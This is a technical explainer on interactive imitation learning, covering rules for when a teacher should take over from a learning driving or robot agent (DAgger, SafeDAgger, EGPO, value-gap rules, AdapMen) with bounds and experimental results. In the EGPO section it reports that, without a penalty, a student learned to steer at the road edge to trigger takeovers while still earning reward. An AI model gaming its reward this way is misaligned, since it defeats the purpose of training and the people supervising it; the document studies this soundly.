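# When a teacher should take over from a learning agent

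## Why a student needs a teacher who can take over

Imitation learning trains an agent, called the student, on examples of a teacher doing the task. The teacher is a human expert or a fixed program that already does the task fairly well, and it need not be perfect. Engineers have used imitation learning for cars, robot arms, computer games and, more recently, language models, largely because showing a good lane change is much easier than writing a formula that rewards one.

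In the simplest version, the teacher records some demonstrations and leaves. In the interactive version, the teacher stays while the student acts and can take over. A takeover, or intervention, is a stretch of steps in which the teacher's actions go to the motors instead of the student's. Someone or something has to decide when it begins, and a bad choice wastes the teacher's time or wrecks the car.

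### States, policies and Q-values

A car learning to drive a stretch of road receives a state at each step (its position in the lane, its speed, what lies ahead) and responds with an action (a steering angle and a pedal position). A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The drive lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. The car earns a reward at each step, say 1 if it is on the road and 0 if it is off. The expected return J(π) is the total reward the car earns under policy π, averaged over many drives. A policy that always keeps the car on the road has J = H.

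Two more quantities score a single moment of the drive. In slightly simplified notation, they are the ones in Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*:

- V(s; π) is the expected reward from state s to the end of the drive if π does all the driving.
- Q(s, a; π) is the expected reward of taking action a in state s now and following π afterwards.

An action's Q-value depends heavily on who drives afterwards. Suppose 100 steps remain, the car is close to the right-hand edge, and the student steers a little further right, so that the wheels drop onto gravel. If the teacher drives from the next step on, the car might lose two steps of reward getting back, and the Q-value of that action is 98. If the student keeps driving and has never seen gravel, the car might stay there for most of the trip, and the Q-value might be 10. The state and action are the same in both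 cases, but a takeover rule based on the first number will behave quite differently from one based on the second.

### Copying the teacher, and why small errors grow

The obvious way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which records pairs of states and teacher's actions and then fits a policy to them with ordinary supervised learning. But the recordings only cover states the teacher visits. For example, a good driver hardly ever leaves the middle of the lane, so the student gets almost no data on what to do near the verge. One small error takes the student to a state where it has less data, which makes another error more likely.

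*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If the student picks the wrong action with probability ε on the states the teacher visits, and each step is worth at most 1, the student's expected return over a horizon of H steps falls short of the teacher's by at most εH². One factor of H appears because the first mistake can happen at any step, and the other because that mistake can lose the reward on every step that follows. The bound is tight in the sense that the loss does grow with the square of the horizon on some problems.

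Suppose the student makes an error once in a thousand steps, and any error puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive. The student loses 4.9 steps of reward on average over 100 steps (the bound is 10) and 18.8 over 200 steps (the bound is 40), so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the loss. If the student lost only the reward for the step on which each error happened, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

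Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that much of the quadratic growth comes from how older analyses measured error. They train the student with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it by the log of one over the probability it gave to the teacher's action, and they measure error over whole drives instead of single steps. Student and teacher pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a drive is the same whichever of them is driving, at least when the teacher always acts the same way in the same state. Cloning then falls short of the teacher by on the order of R·log|Π|/n, where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the student could have learned, and n is the number of demonstrated drives. For the car, R equals H, so the shortfall grows linearly with the length of the road. The result assumes that the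 student can represent the teacher's policy, and the linear growth requires a student that uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical ones do.

That is good news for cloning, but it depends on discrete choices, such as words or button presses, and steering is continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the system damps out disturbances by itself and the teacher is smooth and deterministic. This lower bound covers every algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth, simple policy. Policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or generate actions by diffusion can escape the bound, and so can plain cloning when the demonstrations spread widely enough over the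 possible states. If the system is unstable, though, there are cases that no method can handle from demonstrations alone. Modern robot policies use chunking and diffusion, so the exponential result explains why those techniques help more than it predicts how those policies will perform.

### DAgger: labels on the student's own states

Another remedy is to collect data where the student actually goes. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this in the same 2010 paper and named it DAgger, for dataset aggregation. It runs like this:

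1. The teacher drives a few times, and the student trains on the recordings.
2. The student drives. For every state it visits, the teacher supplies the action the teacher would have taken there.
3. The new pairs of state and teacher's action join all the earlier ones in a single dataset.
4. The student retrains on the whole dataset, and the loop returns to step 2. After the last round, the engineer keeps whichever version of the student does best in validation.

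The algorithm can optionally give the teacher control at random. At each step, the teacher takes over with probability β, which starts at 1 and shrinks from round to round. This is a crude takeover rule because it ignores the state of the car. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, use the same rule, applied once per turn, to train language models that repair software.

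In 2010 Ross and colleagues tried both methods on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Cloning did not improve as the human expert recorded more laps, because the laps were all alike and none showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and the recordings had no example of getting unstuck.

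How much DAgger helps in theory depends on how well the teacher can recover from a mistake, which the recoverability parameter μ measures. For each state s and action a, the gap Q(s, teacher's action; teacher) − Q(s, a; teacher) is the loss from one wrong action if the teacher takes over afterwards. μ is the largest such gap over all states and actions. It might be 2 on a road with a gravel verge, but it can be as large as H on a road along a cliff.

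If the student errs with probability ε on the states that it visits itself, its shortfall is at most μεH. The proof starts with the teacher driving all H steps, then has the student drive the first step, the first two, and so on, with the teacher driving the rest, until the student drives the whole way. Each change reduces the expected reward by at most μ times the probability of a mistake at the added step. With μ = 2, ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the bound is 0.2 steps of reward, compared with 10 for cloning. On the cliff road, the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

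However, the two values of ε are not quite comparable, because a student's own states include those its mistakes lead to, where the right action can be hard to learn. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which cloning converges to the teacher's performance and DAgger may not. It also reports that, on 100 random grid worlds, DAgger clearly beat cloning when the student was a linear model, but the difference disappeared when the student was a deep decision tree able to represent the teacher. The 2024 theory from Foster and colleagues is consistent with these results.

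Human teachers add a problem that the mathematics leaves out. In plain DAgger, a half-trained student drives a real car and the teacher's corrections don't affect the steering, which is unsafe. The teacher must also guess the right steering angle without seeing its effect, which is unnatural for a person. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a main reason for letting the human take full control during corrections. Laskey and colleagues had ten people train a robot to push one object away from a cluster, using both DAgger-style labels and ordinary demonstrations. After 60 trajectories, the robots trained with DAgger-style labels succeeded 40% of the time, and those trained on demonstrations 60%. The pilot was small, but the participants' labels were inconsistent, as one would fear when people can't see the effects of their corrections.

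Tossing a coin to decide whether the teacher or the student drives does not solve the problem. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the two makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for experts to give corrections. A longer takeover avoids both problems because the teacher can act, see the result, and act again.

### When interaction beats cloning

Given how well Foster and colleagues found that cloning works with the right loss, it is unclear whether keeping the teacher involved is worthwhile. They proved that, without further assumptions about the policies the student can learn, no interactive method improves on cloning in general, even when μ is small. But they count the teacher's input in whole drives, so labeling one interesting moment counts the same as labeling all thousand steps.

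Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measure the teacher's effort by single states instead. One state in a recorded demonstration takes 1 unit of effort, and one label on a state the student has reached takes C units, with C at least 1 because such labels are more trouble to give. Their DAgger variant, Stagger, lets the student drive, picks one state at random from the drive, asks the teacher to label only that state, and updates the student at once. After N labels, the student's shortfall is of order μH·log B/N, where B is the number of policies under consideration. Putting the same effort into demonstrations gives cloning a guarantee of order RH·log B/(CN). Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when C is much smaller than R/μ. For the car with H = 100 and a gravel verge, R/μ is 50, so interaction could have the better guarantee even if labelling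 one of the student's own states took several times as much effort as demonstrating one. On the cliff road, R/μ is about 1, and cloning has the better guarantee.

Li and Zhang also study a mixed method that starts from demonstrations and then asks for labels. Its guarantee is close to that of the better of the two methods used alone, and in one constructed case it beats both by a wide margin. That case is like the cliff road with a safe slope beside it and a lay-by below the slope. The teacher never ends up in the lay-by, so recordings never show how to leave it, and a cloned student that arrives there stays. A student that learns only by interaction keeps going over the cliff before it has learned much. Demonstrations that cover the cliff edge, plus a few labels in the lay-by, are enough for the student to match the teacher.

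With half as many labels, Stagger matched or beat cloning on several simulated walking and running tasks, though the gains were smaller on the easier ones. These tasks have continuous actions, while the theorems assume discrete ones and a deterministic teacher whose policy the student can represent. Takeovers also don't fit the cost model exactly. Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of corrective driving may take less effort than labeling each of its states separately, and they leave that case open. But after the first moments of a takeover, the car is in states the teacher steered it into, and the student learns less from those states about its own mistakes.

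### What a takeover scheme has to decide

Any scheme has to settle when a takeover starts, when it stops, and what the student learns from the episode.

Methods for starting a takeover differ mainly in whether a person or an automatic rule watches the student. In a human-gated scheme, a person watches and takes control when it seems necessary. With an automatic rule, which robotics papers call robot-gated, a formula computed during training triggers the takeover. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that human gating requires someone to watch all the time, which is impractical when a few people look after many robots. An automatic rule frees that person, but the formula has to be right. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding needed help can undermine safety or the task itself.

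The timing of a takeover matters even when help is clearly necessary. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one robot policy on a simulated drawer task, using the same number of teacher actions each time and varying only the step at which the teacher took over. Success after training was 42% when the teacher took over immediately and 78% when it took over at step 80. An early takeover uses up teacher actions on things the student can already do, while a late one can miss part of what the student needs to learn. The teacher here was a script and the best step surely depends on the task, but a 36-point difference from timing alone is hard to dismiss. Human teachers often take over late because they have to see an error first. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator can rewind the robot by up to five seconds, so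 that the correction begins before the error has grown.

Handing control back too soon can waste the teacher's time, because each switch of control takes time. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) gives a small example in which each switch takes L units. Ten takeovers of two actions each take 20L + 20 units of the teacher's time, while two takeovers of ten actions each take 4L + 20. With L = 5, that is 120 units against 40 for the same number of demonstrated actions. A rule that returns control at the first sign of improvement therefore uses more of the teacher's time, and many schemes use a separate test for handing control back. For instance, *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) gives the operator control after several of the robot's proposed motions in a row look unlike past successes, and returns control to the robot only after a run of acceptable proposals. It uses a different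 threshold for each direction.

DAgger trains the student on every label. Tang and Zhi train it only on the stretches that the operator drove, and only from attempts that ended in success. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes an entry that came first online and second offline in a robot-folding contest. Its training data from the real robot also include the student's own driving. Human corrections get the most weight and ordinary autonomous stretches get less, with the weight falling to zero over the five seconds before each takeover. The student was going wrong in those seconds, and copying them would teach it to repeat the mistake.

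## Taking over when the student's action differs from the teacher's

The simplest automatic rule compares the student's action with the teacher's in the same state and gives the teacher control when the two are too far apart. If a_S is the student's action and a_T is the teacher's, the teacher takes over when

‖a_S − a_T‖² > τ

where τ is a threshold that the engineer picks. If the car has only a steering wheel, the left-hand side is the squared difference between two steering angles. With more controls, it is the sum of the squared differences. The rule needs no reward and no model of the road, and it remains in use. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, use it to decide when a takeover ends.

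When a teacher gives a probability to every action instead of naming one, it can take over if π_T(a_S | s) < η, meaning that it would rarely choose the student's intended action. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng et al., 2023) analyses the reverse test, which averages the log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's actions. This test depends on the student's whole policy in a state, so it can trigger a takeover even when the student samples an action to which the teacher gives a high probability.

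The probability test is often a distance test with a flexible limit. Suppose the teacher's steering follows a bell curve centred on a_T with standard deviation σ. The student then keeps control as long as

(a_S − a_T)² ≤ 2σ² · ln(1 / (ησ√(2π))).

The student's steering may differ more from the teacher's where the teacher's own steering varies more. With steering on a scale from −1 to 1 and η = 0.05, it may differ by up to 0.16 where σ is 0.05, but only by up to 0.037 where σ is 0.01.

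### SafeDAgger

Computing the difference at every step means asking the teacher at every step, which is exactly what a tired human driver would like to avoid. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore trained a classifier to predict from the camera image whether the difference would exceed τ. They called the method SafeDAgger. It keeps DAgger's loop and changes three things:

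- The classifier trains alongside the student in every round, on frames labelled by whether the student's steering is within the threshold of the teacher's.
- Whenever the classifier predicts a large difference while the student is driving, the teacher takes over.
- Only the states that the classifier flagged join the dataset.

Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1. They chose it so that about a fifth of the initial training frames would count as unsafe, and they left braking out of the comparison.

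The test of SafeDAgger used a racing simulator with seven training tracks and three test tracks. The teacher was a program with access to the position and speed of every car, while the student received only a camera image. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger student drove the test tracks perfectly, and it improved much faster than a student trained with DAgger. Both students received the same number of new examples per round, but the DAgger student's examples were a random sample from a much larger pool, so the gain came from choosing better examples.

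The classifier also worked as a safety device. A student trained only on the first recordings completed all its laps when the classifier could hand control to the teacher, which drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. The frames the classifier flagged mostly showed other cars or sharp bends.

SafeDAgger has trouble, however, correcting a classifier that wrongly passes a state as safe, because the teacher never labels that state and the mistake produces no data that would fix it. In 2021 Hoque and colleagues tested SafeDAgger's rule on a physical robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. It succeeded in 2 of 10 trials. In 3 of the failures, the classifier didn't trigger a takeover when the actual difference was large. The other 5 ran out of time because the classifier kept ending takeovers too early. The teacher's action is known during a takeover, so LazyDAgger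 compares the actual actions instead of predicting the difference, and it requires closer agreement before the student gets control back. It succeeded in 8 trials. In the other 2 it still missed necessary takeovers, because it starts them with the same kind of classifier.

*EnsembleDAgger* (2018) goes back to comparing the actual actions and adds a test of the student's uncertainty.

### EGPO

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies the probability test to a student that learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and learning from the reward. In this method, EGPO, the student proposes an action at each step. If the teacher gives that action a probability of at least η, the car executes it. Otherwise the car executes an action drawn from the teacher's policy, and the step counts as a takeover.

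The student earns reward while the teacher drives, so training can favour actions bad enough to make the teacher take over. EGPO therefore penalises takeovers and adjusts the penalty during training to hold them near a target of 20 steps per drive. When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty, the student learned to steer straight at the edge of the road, and its success rate without the teacher was zero. On the stretches that the teacher drove, EGPO also raises the student's Q-value estimates for the teacher's actions and lowers those for the student's own.

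The safety guarantee assumes that in every state, the teacher has a probability of at most ε of choosing an action that leads straight to an unsafe state. Let V be the expected number of failures during training, with a failure t steps ahead counted as γᵗ for some γ below 1. The theorem states that

V ≤ ε/(1−γ) · [1 + 1/η + γK/(1−γ)]

where K is the size of the largest set of actions that the rule accepts in any state. Each term in the brackets has its own source:

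- The 1 covers the teacher's own failures, which add up to at most ε/(1−γ).
- The 1/η covers dangerous actions that the rule accepts. The teacher gives all dangerous actions together a probability of at most ε, and an accepted action needs at least η, so the dangerous part of the accepted set has a size of at most ε/η.
- The last term covers failures further on, after an accepted action has taken the car somewhere the teacher might not have gone.

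A higher η makes the bound smaller, because the rule accepts fewer actions. But the bound is loose. If the teacher errs at most once in 10,000 steps, γ is 0.99, η is 0.05 and K is 1, the bound is 1.2 failures, which is 120 times the bound for the teacher driving alone. The assumption is also demanding, because it covers every state, including skids the teacher would never have got into.

The proof also assumes that the student's probability for any action is at most 1. This holds for button presses, where the rule does better than the theorem guarantees because it accepts no immediately dangerous action if η is greater than ε. But a probability density over steering angles can exceed 1, so a student could concentrate on a narrow band of dangerous angles within the accepted range. The experiments use continuous steering and acceleration, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

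The experiments themselves went well. Peng and colleagues trained on 100 scenes in the MetaDrive simulator and tested the student, without the teacher, on 50 new ones:

| Method | Success rate | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| DAgger | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The cloned student had few collisions partly because it drove at 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO. EGPO also had the advantage of training with the reward, but its success rate was still 0.79 with the reward set to zero. Peng and colleagues also tried replacing the probability test with a hand-written rule that called in the teacher when the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. The success rate fell to 0.57, so at least with a teacher this good, a crude measure of danger worked less well than a good measure of disagreement.

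In a small trial with a human teacher, the student reached 90% success after 15,000 steps on a single map. The trial provides little evidence about the probability test because the person decided when to take over.

Peng and colleagues reported that takeovers became less frequent as the student learned. When Xue and colleagues reran EGPO in 2023, they found that its intervention rate stayed high compared with that of a rule based on expected reward, because the teacher kept stepping in whenever the student drove differently from it. They also found that a weak teacher limited the student's performance.

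### A harmless difference and a fatal one

In this example, a car travels at 72 km/h and uses SafeDAgger's threshold of 0.0025. A steering value of 1 turns the front wheels by 30 degrees, the wheelbase is 2.7 metres, and the car sets a new steering angle every half second. In both situations below, the teacher would drive straight on and the student steers slightly to the right.

| | Middle lane of an empty three-lane road | Mountain road beside a drop |
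|---|---|---|
| Teacher's steering | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Student's steering | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Squared difference | 0.0064 | 0.0016 |
| Takeover? | Yes | No |
| Sideways drift in half a second | 78 cm | 39 cm |
| Room on the right | Over 4 m | 30 cm |

On the empty road, the teacher takes over even though the student could steer back during the next half second and end up harmlessly about a metre and a half to the right. On the mountain road, the student keeps control and the car goes over the edge before the next check.

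Changing τ can't fix this, because the harmless difference on the empty road is larger than the dangerous one on the mountain road. Any threshold low enough to catch the mistake on the mountain road also triggers a takeover on the empty one. More frequent checks would help if the teacher responds to the drift by steering sharply away from the edge, since the difference would then grow. But if the teacher corrects gently, its action could stay within 0.05 of the student's until the car goes over the edge.

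The probability test might get both cases right, but only if the teacher is more precise where precision matters. If the teacher's steering has a standard deviation of 0.05 on the empty road and 0.01 beside the drop, then with η = 0.05 the student keeps control on the road and loses it beside the drop. But a teacher that always passes an obstacle on the left out of habit will take over from a student that passes it just as safely on the right.

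### When disagreement means harm

The difference between the student's and teacher's actions measures how much they disagree, but the harm depends on what happens next. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, made this objection to DAgger, which treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. In their example, which also involves a cliff, the teacher goes straight once the car has left the road, so the student can easily match its actions.

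A student that does exactly what the teacher would do loses nothing compared with the teacher. For small differences, the loss depends on how quickly the Q-value falls as the action moves away from the teacher's. If the teacher drives afterwards and the Q-value falls by at most L per unit of distance, a step that passes the test lowers the Q-value by at most L√τ. L is small on the empty road but enormous beside the drop, where the same τ allows a disaster.

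A large difference between the student's action and the teacher's reliably means harm only when there is one good action and straying from it hurts performance, as in balancing a pole. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl et al., 2025) tested several thresholds for LazyDAgger on simulated robots. When the student regained control at a difference of 0.5 instead of 0.1, its final reward fell by 70% on a double pendulum but by only 11% on a running robot. The robots have different numbers of joints, so the distances aren't quite comparable, but the large gap between the two reward losses suggests that the student can differ from the teacher far more without harm when running.

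Driving is somewhere in between. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models in a simulator and compared their steering errors on recorded drives with how often they reached their destination. Among the half with the smallest errors, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two models had similar errors, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. Codevilla and colleagues point out that random errors may only make a car wobble, while a steady bias to one side ends in a crash.

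Those figures are probably too pessimistic for a takeover rule, because the rule compares actions in the states the student reaches. The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras facing left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has strayed.

Later work also finds a loose connection between a model's error and how well it drives. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest error drove worst, but the one with the smallest error did not drive best. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites a result from Waymo that error on recorded drives predicts failures well within one family of models and poorly across families. This is fairly encouraging for a takeover rule, because the rule follows a single student as it improves, but a falling average error still doesn't show which moments are dangerous.

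Comparing where the actions lead may help. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) runs the student's and the teacher's controls through a model of the car's motion and measures the distance between the resulting paths. This distance tracked driving success better than differences in steering or acceleration did. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues tried a rougher version, summing speed-weighted steering errors over several steps, and found no improvement. Even an accurate path has to be checked against the road, because a 39-centimetre difference that is harmless in the middle lane is too much beside the drop.

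## Taking over when the student's action would lose value

A teacher that compares the Q-values of its own action and the student's leaves the student in control on the empty road and takes over beside the drop. On the empty road, the teacher could correct the drift without losing any reward, so the two actions have the same Q-value. Beside the drop, the student's action ends the drive, so its Q-value is lower by all the reward the car could still have earned. But someone has to supply a reward function and a reliable estimate of how much reward each action will bring, which a rule based on the difference between the actions doesn't need.

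### Advice on a budget

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let a teacher advise a student up to a fixed number of times. The teacher was a program that had already learned a game by reinforcement learning, so it had Q-values. The student was learning the same game from scratch, sometimes with a different algorithm or a different description of the screen. The student always took the advised action, so each piece of advice was in effect a takeover lasting one step. It then learned from the reward that followed, as if it had chosen the action itself.

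The obvious plan, early advising, uses up the advice at the start, when the student knows least. Importance advising saves it for states in which the choice of action matters, as measured by

I(s) = max Q(s, a; teacher) − min Q(s, a; teacher)

where the maximum and minimum run over all the actions available in state s. The teacher gives advice when I(s) reaches a threshold t. In Pac-Man, all directions are worth about the same in an empty corridor, but at a junction with a ghost nearby, one wrong turn can end the game. Clouse had introduced this measure in a 1996 thesis to estimate how confident a student was, using the student's half-learned Q-values. Torrey and Taylor computed it from the teacher's.

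However, I(s) doesn't depend on what the student is about to do. Every state on the mountain road is important, because some action always leads over the edge, so the teacher would waste advice on a student that was already steering straight. Torrey and Taylor therefore added mistake correcting, in which the student announces its action and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the action differs from the one the teacher would take. For students that can't announce their actions, they introduced predictive advising, which uses a classifier trained on the student's recent play to predict its next action.

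In Pac-Man, the student trained for 1,000 games, and the teacher could give advice 1,000 times in total, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Importance advising usually helped slightly more than early advising, and mistake correcting helped more than either. Predictive advising sometimes matched mistake correcting when its classifier was right about 80% of the time, but did slightly worse than importance advising when accuracy fell to 61%. Only mistake correcting and predictive advising let a teacher with a poorer description of the game speed up a student with a better one, and the student went on to outscore the teacher. The differences were smaller in Mountain Car, a simpler task in which no single move is fatal. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, which makes every method with a threshold look better.

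In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) returned to Pac-Man and found that a teacher's average score and the variation in its scores relative to that average both matter when choosing an adviser.

Importance is harder to measure when actions are continuous, because the possible actions, such as steering angles, can't all be listed. When Xue and colleagues reran importance advising in a driving simulator, they sampled ten actions from the teacher's policy and took the range of their Q-values. That range can leave out the danger entirely, because a good teacher rarely samples the action a bad student would choose.

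Even mistake correcting can waste advice. Suppose that going straight is worth 100, bearing left is worth 99.5, and turning right leads off a cliff and is worth 0. If the student chooses left, the teacher steps in because the state is highly important and the student's action differs from its own, but this saves only half a point. The decision should depend on the difference in value between the teacher's action and the one the student has chosen.

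### The value-gap rule

That difference is the value gap. If the student chooses its action at random from a policy, the rule averages over the possible actions, and the teacher takes over when

V(s; teacher) − E[Q(s, a_S; teacher)] > ε

where ε is a threshold measured in units of reward. Xue and colleagues analysed this rule in 2023 and built a method on it called TS2C.

Both terms assume that the teacher will drive from the next step on, although the student may well keep control. Each check can therefore overestimate the reward that follows, and small losses can add up. When the car drops onto the gravel verge, the gap is 2, so with ε = 3 the student keeps control. At the next step, staying on the gravel loses about one more step of reward than leaving it at once, so the gap is 1 and the student keeps control again. The car can spend the entire drive on the gravel without triggering a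 takeover. With ε = 0.5, the teacher would have taken over before the wheels left the road.

A bound on the total loss follows from the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Call the combination of student and teacher that actually drives the mixed policy, and count a reward t steps ahead as γᵗ. The lemma states that

J(mixed) − J(teacher) = E[ Σ γᵗ · (Q(s_t, a_t; teacher) − V(s_t; teacher)) ]

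where the average runs over drives by the mixed policy. The proof replaces the teacher one step at a time, like the one for DAgger's bound.

On steps where the teacher drives, the term in brackets averages zero. On steps where the student drives, the rule guarantees that it averages at least −ε. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1−γ). If w is the share of steps that the student drives, with step t given weight γᵗ, then

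J(mixed) ≥ J(teacher) − wε/(1−γ).

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the student drives 90% of the steps. With ε = 0.5, the bound permits a loss of 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. If the car can earn at most 1 per step, its largest possible return is 100, so it could lose nearly half of that return. With ε = 0.01, the permitted loss is 0.9.

Xue and colleagues write the bound with 1 − β in place of the student's unweighted share of the steps, where β is an intervention rate that gives more weight to states in which the two policies differ more. Their proof doesn't support that weighting, and a small example shows that the weighted bound can fail.

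In a hypothetical game of separate rounds, the player presses one of two buttons, and the correct one pays 10 points more. The teacher always presses the correct one. In a tenth of the rounds, picked at random, the student always presses the wrong one, so the gap is 10 and the teacher takes over. In the other rounds, the student presses the wrong one 5% of the time. The gap is then 0.5, which doesn't exceed ε = 0.5, so the student plays. With γ = 0.99, the mixed policy earns 45 points less than the teacher, which is exactly the loss that the bound permits when β is the plain share. But the weighted β is 0.69, because the policies differ twenty times as much in the rounds that the teacher takes over, and the bound then permits a loss of only 15.5. The appendix also states the bound without the factor 1 − β, which is correct and permits a loss of 50 here.

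Xue and colleagues point out that their bound for the log-probability rule grows with 1/(1−γ)², and their bound for the value gap with only 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100. Part of this advantage comes from how ε is defined, because it is an amount of future reward and so already includes the consequences of an action. If an engineer sets ε to 1% of the largest possible return, which itself grows with 1/(1−γ), the value-gap bound also grows with 1/(1−γ)². A more solid advantage is that the value gap is large in the dangerous states and small in the others.

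The bound is also far too loose to explain how the rule performs in practice. Xue and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.2 in their driving experiments, and kept takeovers below 5% of steps. At those settings, the bound allows a loss of at least 114 points, while the bonus for reaching the destination is 20. If the rule works there, it must be because most of the student's steps lose far less than ε.

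The same accounting can measure what takeovers gain. *UOPD* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, writes the improvement in return as a sum over takeovers, where each term compares the teacher's action with the student's proposal it replaced. Return can therefore improve even if some takeovers do harm, as long as the average one helps. Cai and colleagues do without a reward by learning a proxy Q-value from the human's and the student's actions. Their student asks for help when the proxy value of its own action exceeds a threshold.

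### Deriving the rule from the goal of teaching

The bound above applies to the drives that student and teacher share during training, but training is meant to produce a student that drives well alone. In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) start from that goal and arrive at the same rule, which they use in a method called AdapMen.

The student in AdapMen retrains only on the steps where the teacher took over. The derivation assumes that the retrained student still gets a share ε_b of those steps wrong, and that its behaviour everywhere else stays the same. Its shortfall then splits into two parts:

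J(teacher) − J(new student) = [J(teacher) − J(mixed)] + [J(mixed) − J(new student)]

The first bracket is the sum of the value gaps on the steps the old student controlled, by the performance-difference lemma. The second bracket comes only from the takeover steps, because the new student behaves like the mixed policy on all other steps. On each takeover step, the new student errs with probability ε_b, and an error reduces the value by at most Δ, the largest possible Q-value.

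So at every step, leaving the student in control loses the value gap, and taking over loses up to Δε_b. Choosing the smaller loss gives the rule that the teacher takes over when the value gap is at least Δε_b. Two lines of the published derivation reverse the sign of the value gap, but the rule is right. With Δ = 100 and ε_b = 0.01, the threshold is 1.

A takeover has a downside even when the teacher's time is free, because it adds corrections that the student has to reproduce when it drives alone. If the student already has a nearly harmless way of handling a bend, replacing it with the teacher's way gives the student one more thing to get wrong.

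The derivation simplifies the problem by minimising an upper bound on the shortfall and by choosing the option that adds less to that bound in each state, as if the choice had no effect on which states come next. It also assumes that retraining doesn't change the student's other behaviour, which is optimistic for a neural network. Since Δ is usually unknown, Liu and colleagues replace Δε_b with a threshold p, which AdapMen adjusts automatically during training.

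For a drive of H steps with rewards of at most 1, they bound the trained student's shortfall by

pH + δε_bH²

where δ is the intervention rate. The first term is the loss from small mistakes that the teacher let pass, and the second is the loss from corrections that the student failed to learn. With H = 100 and ε_b = 0.01, a threshold of 0.1 that leads to takeovers on 5% of steps gives 10 + 5 = 15. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 might raise the intervention rate to 20%, and the bound would be 1 + 20 = 21. The bound for cloning with the same error rate is 100, though the comparison is a little unfair, because AdapMen's ε_b covers only states that the student has already got wrong once.

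Liu and colleagues also show that the shortfall grows roughly in proportion to H if the value gaps average about ε_b and the probability of a larger gap falls off exponentially. Unlike DAgger's bound, this one doesn't include the recoverability parameter μ, but its condition rules out some of the same cases. A student that steers off a cliff once in a hundred steps, and loses an average of 50 steps of reward each time, has an average gap of 0.5. That is fifty times its error rate, and the ratio grows with the length of the road. In the tasks that Liu and colleagues tested, the probability of large gaps did fall off fast enough.

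### How AdapMen performed

In the MetaDrive driving simulator, the teacher was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which came with Q-values of its own. Liu and colleagues also tried Q-values that they had estimated from only five of the teacher's drives. The average returns were:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| AdapMen with the teacher's own Q-values | 497 |
| AdapMen with estimated Q-values | 397 |
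| Behaviour cloning | 376 |
| DAgger | 366 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 197 |
| Driving by the estimated Q-values alone | 22 |

Liu and colleagues describe the damage from estimating the Q-values as slight, but estimating them cuts AdapMen's lead over cloning from 120 points to 20. Most of its advantage in this test therefore came from having good Q-values, which real teachers rarely provide. The estimated Q-values still helped, which is surprising because a car that used them to choose its actions could barely drive. Judging whether a proposed action is much worse than the teacher's seems easier than finding a good action. A substitute measure based on how much the two policies' action probabilities differ did about as well as the teacher's own Q-values.

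EnsembleDAgger triggered few takeovers, but its student drove badly. DAgger did no better than behavioral cloning, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the many driving mistakes that no teacher can undo.

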